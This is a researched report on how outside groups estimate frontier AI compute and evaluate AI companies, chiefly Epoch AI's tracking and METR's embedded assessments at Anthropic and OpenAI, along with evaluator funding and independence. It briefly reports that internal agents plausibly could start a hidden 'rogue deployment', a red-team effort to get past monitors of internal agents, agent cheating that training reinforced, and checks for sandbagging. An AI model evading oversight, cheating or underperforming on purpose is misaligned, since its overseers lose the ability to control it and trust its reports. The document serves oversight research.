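Companies don't have to disclose that they have trained a very large model, so Epoch AI searches for these models itself. It says it reviews recent releases from companies with enough chips to train one, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance. It also checks benchmark rankings and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. A language model becomes a candidate if it performs at least as well as the weakest of three early models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese developers, Epoch AI uses Chinese rankings and a lower threshold, so a model only has to outperform models known to be just under 10^25 FLOP.

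Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compares the quality of their output with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. People preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI judges that these models probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models above that threshold.

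The latest published count is 33 models, plus 22 that Epoch AI thinks are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out. Variants of the same model don't count separately. The quality of the evidence varies widely:

| Epoch AI's rating | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | Llama 3.1-405B, Grok-3 |
| Low-precision | 14 | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Speculative | 10 | Claude Opus 4, o3, Sora |

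Eight of the ten speculative entries have no compute figure. Epoch AI includes o1 and o3, for example, because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had the chips to do it. Most models in the high-precision group have a publicly known size and public training data.

The count is also out of date. The list stops at models from around mid-2025 and omits Grok 4, although Epoch AI elsewhere estimates its training compute at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The leading companies have released many models since then, so the real number is very probably higher than 33. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a count of between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

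For the newest models, often only guesses are available. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, estimates the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 1.3×10^27 FLOP, more than twice the figure for Grok 4. This could be right, but it is based on the poster's reasoning about hardware and model size, not on anything Anthropic has published.

### Watching data centres

A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to keep secret than a training run. Epoch AI finds large AI data centres through news reports, company announcements and its own searches of satellite images. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

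Epoch AI also estimates how much power the computers use from the cooling equipment, because nearly all of that power turns into heat. It counts and measures the cooling units and their fans, then estimates their capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in the building's permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

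Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI thinks 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true power capacity, which is far more accurate than estimates of most closed models' training compute. Some errors are large. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building that size. Amazon's standard data centres are harder to estimate because they have no obvious fans on the outside.

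Permits provide a separate check, because a US data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application often lists their number and power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, which gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. But permits describe plans, which can change, and many places don't publish them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, although its method is public, unlike that of the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its model.

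To get from power to computing capacity, Epoch AI divides the power by the amount each chip and its share of the other equipment need. It often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. It gives the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI lists these as the three largest sites by power:

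| Site | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

New Carlisle uses the most power of the three but has the least computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. Ranking companies' computing capacity by power use alone can therefore give the wrong order.

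In November 2026 the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that in early December the database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

### Clusters and chip sales

Epoch AI's older database of more than 500 GPU clusters (groups of AI chips on one site) relies mainly on company and press reports, so its coverage is better for companies that disclose more. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that the database contained 10% to 20% of the world's cluster capacity in early 2025, including 43% of Meta's but only 10% of Amazon's cloud division's and none of Apple's. It had less than 4% of Google's own chips, so it can't be used to compare Meta with Google.

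Epoch AI withholds the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. It does this to protect its sources, after reports that attention from American think tanks had made Chinese organisations less open. As a result, outsiders can't check those entries.

Chip sales give a more complete view of total AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes sales estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. By the end of 2025, these companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running, because chips take around three months to install.

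Sales figures don't always show where the chips ended up. In trade data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calls this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is suggestive, but trade records can disagree for other reasons.

### From a company's chips to a training run

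OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so neither sales nor ownership data directly show how much computing power they have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from OpenAI's statement that it used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Given the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, this implies about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million. The two estimates are close, which makes the figure quite trustworthy, although the previous year's estimate was about a third higher by the spending method than by the power method.

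The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main source is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, though cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain why the spending ratio is lower than the capacity ratio. Using physical tracking, Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site alone gave Anthropic the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, which fits its overall estimate of 1.19 million for the company.

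The range for Google DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI probably had slightly more than DeepMind at the end of 2025, but the ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be reversed.

A company's total computing capacity limits how much training it can do. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3.6×10^27 operations in 30 days. This is enough for seven training runs the size of Grok 4's or about 170 the size of GPT-4's, but the total doesn't show whether OpenAI did either. About half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest served customers. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training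 runs.

The ceiling is more informative for the largest runs. With 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation, a company would need about 73 days and 145 megawatts to perform 5×10^26 operations. A site of that size is hard to hide, so a company without access to one probably hasn't done such a run. But 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 15 days using only about 15 megawatts, and Epoch AI acknowledges it may miss data centres below 100 megawatts.

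Epoch AI often doesn't know who is using the chips, even at a site it tracks closely. Cloud companies may divide a site between customers under secret contracts, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Satellite images can show that a building is running, but not whether its chips are training one large model, testing hundreds of small ones or answering customers' questions.

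## Evaluations with access to company models and records

A company's own records can show what its chips are doing, which satellite images can't. A few outside evaluators, most often METR, have persuaded AI companies to give them access to unreleased models, internal data and staff. In return, the companies usually keep some control over what the evaluators publish.

### What released models leave out

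A company can use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that METR learned about at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October, and had released none of them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that such models are placed on the same timeline as public ones by the date most employees could start using them.

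Without these models, the public record can mislead. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the scores of the internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

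Tests of a released model also can't show what data the company trained it on, how much of the company's research it now does, or whether anyone would notice if copies of it working inside the company began to misbehave. An evaluator needs records, interviews and access to the company's systems to answer these questions.

### Tests before release

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. This access then seems to have stopped. A LessWrong post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, disputed the belief that METR had a standing arrangement with the companies, and added that other evaluators also seemed to get little access before release. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* fits this account, with no entries between March 2023 and August 2024.

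Access has since improved. METR tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. For GPT-5, it also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" of questions meant to reveal whether anything had made the test results misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its measurements. METR also had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The checklist still depends on the company answering truthfully, although a company takes a greater risk by lying in response to a direct question than by not disclosing a problem.

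Tests before release come too late for risks that begin inside the company, where staff may already be using the model. In January 2025, METR argued that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage the risks of AI (METR, *Updates*).

### Reviews of company risk reports

METR has also checked companies' arguments about their own models. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR received existing, unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It combined these with its own earlier measurements of Claude models' time horizons.

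In spring 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice, first the version of 11 February and then a revised text it received on 3 March. METR published both reviews and explained how they differed, so the original criticism remained public after Anthropic revised the report.

In May, METR used the same procedure for the "Risks from automated R&D" section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued in that section that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field was very low. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim.

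METR's main complaint was about a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed it. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer questions of this kind accurately. A small survey can miss a sizeable minority. For example, if 20 randomly chosen employees answered and none thought the model could do a researcher's job, as many as 14% of all employees might still think it could, since a random sample of 20 would miss a group of that size about one time in twenty. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no", a small error that matters more in a small survey.

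The argument also had a flaw that a larger survey would not have fixed. Anthropic considered the danger of a model that fully automates research, but a model could greatly speed up human researchers long before it replaced them. Dangerous abilities might then arrive much sooner than the company had planned for.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. The tests are the better evidence, because a company that had automated its research might not announce it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

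METR's second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, took into account Anthropic's planned changes to the section but again found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Both reviews covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so they did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model whose time horizon METR estimated that month.

METR could not make Anthropic fix the argument or delay a model, but it could publish its disagreement. Someone who read only the risk report would not have known about the survey's faults.

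### Four companies in one report

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to regularly assess the risk from each company as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry. The first was the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies might act against the companies' wishes.

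According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time. This access included the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. The main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

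This conclusion depends on what the internal models can do and how closely the companies monitor them, so no outsider could have reached it from released models. Because the report covers four companies, it is also harder to dismiss a problem as one developer's mistake. But METR collected its evidence between 16 February and 16 March, so the evidence was at least six weeks old when the report came out.

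The companies had the right to redact information from METR's report before publication. METR stated that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers could therefore see most of the evidence that mattered, unlike in METR's later study of the speed of Anthropic's research.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators have also begun to work inside the companies. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week project in which one of its staff tried to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October it published the results of a similar three-week pilot at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

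Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes this access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies.

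METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* sets out.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (includes SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit) | Enough for a narrow review | Anthropic must give permission |
| Middle | More information | The evaluator, without Anthropic's approval |
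| Highest (METR) | Close to what Anthropic's employees see | The evaluator, but Anthropic may request limited redactions |

In the highest tier, Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's assessments. It may ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, confidential legal advice and some details of model architecture. METR may then tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, so excessive redaction would be embarrassing for Anthropic but is still possible.

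In the lowest tier, Anthropic can prevent publication. Even if it never does, readers can't tell whether an evaluator found nothing worrying or found something Anthropic chose not to release. A published review from that tier is therefore weaker evidence than the same review from a higher tier.

UA.News reports that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement. OpenAI has also had the right to redact METR's work, including the August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One reader of that investigation objected that no report is independent if its subject can cut parts of it and refuse access next time. The concern about future access also applies to Anthropic's highest tier, where Anthropic can't block a critical report but its statement doesn't oblige it to give METR access for the next one.

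### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This was METR's most detailed study inside a single company. It began before Anthropic set up the tiers, and Anthropic treats it as separate from them. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

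METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It also received benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided certain topics. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

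Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the roughly 300 models in AECI come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few scores link the public data to the internal benchmarks, so AECI scores can't be compared with scores on the public index. METR avoided this problem by comparing growth rates before and after October 2025 on the same scale.

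| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed and got estimates from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up, to 2.9. Most of these estimates fit the data about equally well.

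The figure for all developers is lower. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Underestimating the earlier rate would inflate the ratio. In a hypothetical example, if Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.5 points, the ratio would fall to 1.4 with no change in recent progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, mentions the lower figure among the study's important limitations but still considers the central finding significant.

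METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, this means that a pace that doubled with AI's help would have risen to about 1.2 times the old one without it. The division between AI and other causes is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about it, and one thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

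Staff reported far larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were right, research as a whole could speed up by much less. Suppose half of a project's time goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments. If coding becomes 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its former time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

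METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator with only a few days might have settled on one of those earlier views.

The study mainly covers tasks with clear answers, a weakness it shares with most benchmarks, and METR warned that it might therefore have overestimated the acceleration. It might also have underestimated it, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI had sometimes understated the models' practical effects. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project settled on a doubling. The benchmarks alone support only the weaker claim that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has probably sped up, by an amount that could be small or very large.

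### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. Its findings did depend on that information, and METR stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

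According to METR, Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that competitors could use to speed up their own work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions more fully. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the speedup could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

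This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method that competitors could copy. The argument is harder to judge for the redactions as a whole, because protecting the public and protecting Anthropic's lead would often require removing the same information. Only Anthropic and METR know how much of the redacted material would have helped another developer.

METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust that METR was honest and that it weighed the ambiguous evidence well.

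Before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued against this kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants them to see enough evidence to form their own views. Companies could then learn from one another's safety work, and scientists outside the industry could help to set standards. Readers could also tell a thorough evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came close to this ideal, even though OpenAI had the right to redact it. How much a company removes therefore seems to depend on the subject as well as the contract, since an account of an accident gives away less than an account of how to train models faster.

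The acceleration study also shows what an evaluator can contribute when much of the evidence is secret. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

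The public statement was close to Anthropic's best estimate but left out how near that estimate was to two. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a criticism nobody could have made from the public version alone.

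One remedy is to let someone else check the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report from Anthropic. A second evaluator with the same access could also test METR's interpretation, but Anthropic has given no one else its highest tier of access. The terms of that tier should make it harder for Anthropic to redact so much, since data on research speed is neither customer data nor legal advice. How much harder depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture" and on whether it has other categories it can use to justify redactions.

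### How much access is enough

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says evaluators should have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. To make the term more precise, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a taxonomy of access for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate categories because evaluators often get too little of all three.

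Having more model access, time or information doesn't make up for lacking one of the others. In a typical test before release, the evaluator can use the model but has little time and little information about how the company made it. In the acceleration study, METR had 11 weeks and a great deal of information but did not use the newest models. If both evaluators described their work only as "external evaluation", readers would not know that they could have missed very different things.

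METR's own proposal starts from what the public needs to know about three subjects: whether a company's training might hide signs that its models are misaligned, whether agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For each, it describes the analysis needed and how a company could work with METR to share the results. This makes gaps easier to spot than a general promise of access does. But METR wrote the proposal with itself as the evaluator, and another organisation might choose different questions.

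More access also creates security risks. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to reach public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds secrets from several companies is an attractive target, so those companies have a legitimate reason to limit what leaves their buildings. Anthropic has evaluators use its own laptops and offices, which may reduce this risk but also makes them depend on the company's equipment.

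Even unlimited access is of little use with too few people. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Banks get teams of inspectors, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Krell expects the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and warns that anything they don't reach will go unmentioned. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped that other companies would do the same.

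The acceleration study took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, to cover one main subject with a lot of help from Anthropic's staff. At that rate, six people could complete about ten such studies a year, which is enough to investigate the most important questions at one company but not to certify that everything else there is in order. Krell's own test is whether Anthropic adds more embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

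## Funding, conflicts of interest and standards for evaluators

An evaluator's independence from an AI company depends on who pays the evaluator, who controls its access, who decides what it can publish, and whether its staff have ties to the company. Evaluators are often independent in some of these ways but not others. Even one that works in the company's offices, on the company's laptops, may be independent in other ways. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Artificial Analysis can test any released model as a paying customer, but it has only the access that customers have.

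### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by mathematicians. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI demonstrated its new reasoning model, o3, which scored just over 25%.

Shortly before that demonstration, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but not what OpenAI had received in return. In January 2025 a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. OpenAI also had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50 problems. The public learned of OpenAI's role about six weeks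 after the launch, and of its access to the solutions about ten weeks after the launch.

The contract explains only part of the delay. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, asked before the November launch, and got an answer just before the o3 demonstration. But the contract always allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and many never heard this. According to The Decoder, the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised.

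Besiroglu said in the LessWrong thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI added that the company had not used them to guide the development of o1 or o3. This second assurance matters because a company can exploit a test without training on it, for example by building several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Outsiders could not check either statement because Epoch AI had not yet finished the set with hidden solutions.

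OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test. Epoch AI suggested some innocent reasons for the gap between this score and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and it had tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had demonstrated.

The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180, those 45 answers alone would have given a score of 16%. The other differences could easily account for the rest, so the gap is weak evidence that OpenAI misused the solutions and better evidence that a score from a launch event can be far above what the released model achieves. Epoch AI published this unwelcome result even though OpenAI had paid for the benchmark,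 which counts in favour of Epoch AI's editorial independence.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both to the public. OpenAI gets the questions but not the solutions for the 50 held-out problems. If an OpenAI model did much better on the other 250, that would suggest it had benefited from access to their solutions. But 50 problems are too few to detect a small advantage. For a model that scores around 25%, the standard error is about 6 points on 50 problems and 3 points on 250, so a difference of up to about 13 points could easily be due to chance. Tier 4, a harder section that OpenAI also commissioned, has only 20 held-out problems.

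Models have improved on the early scores, and by January 2026 they had between them solved 17 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI. That count is probably well out of date, because the best models have since passed the level at which a simplified version of Epoch AI's capability index predicts a score of 50% on Tier 4. Epoch AI has also been developing a benchmark of open problems, which no mathematician has solved but whose solutions a program can check. Because the solutions don't exist yet, no company can obtain them in advance, although OpenAI did commission work on the checking program.

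### Who pays the evaluators

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more and most paid engagements worth at least $30,000. Epoch AI's clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the British government, the EU's AI Office and investment firms. The page gives amounts for nearly all the donations but for none of the paid engagements. The listed donations for 2025 total about $10 million, and Epoch AI says it raised $10.3 million that year from donors and collaborators. If both figures use the same accounting, paid engagements were a small part of its income.

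Epoch AI depends far more on Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, than on any client. Coefficient Giving has given it about $48 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the donations with listed amounts. Epoch AI could probably replace an AI company's business more easily than this support. Epoch AI also holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio, so it gains a little when investors become more optimistic about AI.

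METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its tests. According to MINT Research, AVERI similarly turns down cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but takes API credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

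Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, charges for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as evaluators in established industries do, at least until a better system exists. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, asks some companies to cover its costs and works for others without payment.

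| Evaluator | Support from AI companies | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Fees for commissioned work | Considers editorial independence when it chooses clients; lists larger engagements |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | No fee depends on the result; staff with a financial interest in a company don't evaluate it |
| SecureBio | Costs of some assessments | No payment depends on the result; reports disclose any payment |
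| METR | Free model use | No payment for risk assessments |
| AVERI | Free API credits | No cash from frontier AI companies or their executives |

Commercial evaluators such as Gray Swan have a more obvious conflict, because a company they rank badly may also be a customer. Scale AI offers model testing to AI developers and was the first outside evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI.

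The case for commissions is that they can fund work that is useful beyond the client. Google DeepMind funded the research behind Epoch AI's capability index, and OpenAI funded a benchmark that Epoch AI can use to test any company's models. Epoch AI says that in other projects it gives the client a private report and publishes the data. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit mainly on its public research. Without commissions, it would depend even more on one donor.

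Clients can influence which questions an evaluator studies even if they never interfere with the answers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all paid Epoch AI for work on mathematics, a field in which their models were improving quickly. Such commissions could produce reports that are each accurate but together give a flattering picture.

Evaluators also have ties to one another. METR paid Epoch AI to help develop a software benchmark, and in January 2026 Epoch AI's board included Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. Agreement between the two organisations is therefore not fully independent confirmation, though these ties don't suggest that either's results are wrong.

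### Dependence on access

A company can influence an evaluator it doesn't pay, because it decides whether to invite that evaluator back. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluations usually happen because the company has allowed or commissioned them. The company sets the terms in both cases. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people who test models without an invitation may lose their access or face legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour" to protect them.

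An evaluator that fears losing access may soften a conclusion or avoid a sensitive subject. But published assessments could be biased even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict and half are lenient, and companies invite back only the lenient ones. Every evaluator would report its sincere opinion, but the public would see almost no reports from strict evaluators.

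The agreed scope of an assessment can also leave out important questions. METR took no fee for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but MINT Research reports that the terms METR had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. In an account published the same day as METR's, OpenAI said that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. METR could not check this part of the explanation, which may matter most for preventing another incident.

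One case also suggests that evaluators can criticise a company without losing access. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access only months after METR had twice criticised its argument about automated research. The case doesn't show how other companies would react, or whether a less prominent evaluator could have been as blunt.

Companies also advise evaluators on how to test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says the company gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models. The playbook also asks those who measure capabilities to run at least one baseline test in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. This is sound advice, since a poor scaffold can hide a dangerous ability, but it gives the company some say in the method. The playbook covers valid tests and clear reports at length but doesn't discuss who should pay for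 evaluations.

Contracts can limit some of this influence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends clear access rights, so that a company can't restrict a review halfway through or stop an evaluator from following up a worrying finding. It also suggests rotating evaluators, because people who work with the same company for years may become too trusting. Kalkar and colleagues are more sceptical and worry that embedded evaluators will make testing on the companies' terms seem normal.

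### Ties between staff and companies

Many people with the skills to evaluate frontier models have worked at the companies that make them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that these people may still own shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to be hired by a company they are assessing. Apollo Research deals with the first problem by barring anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but this doesn't address hopes of a future job.

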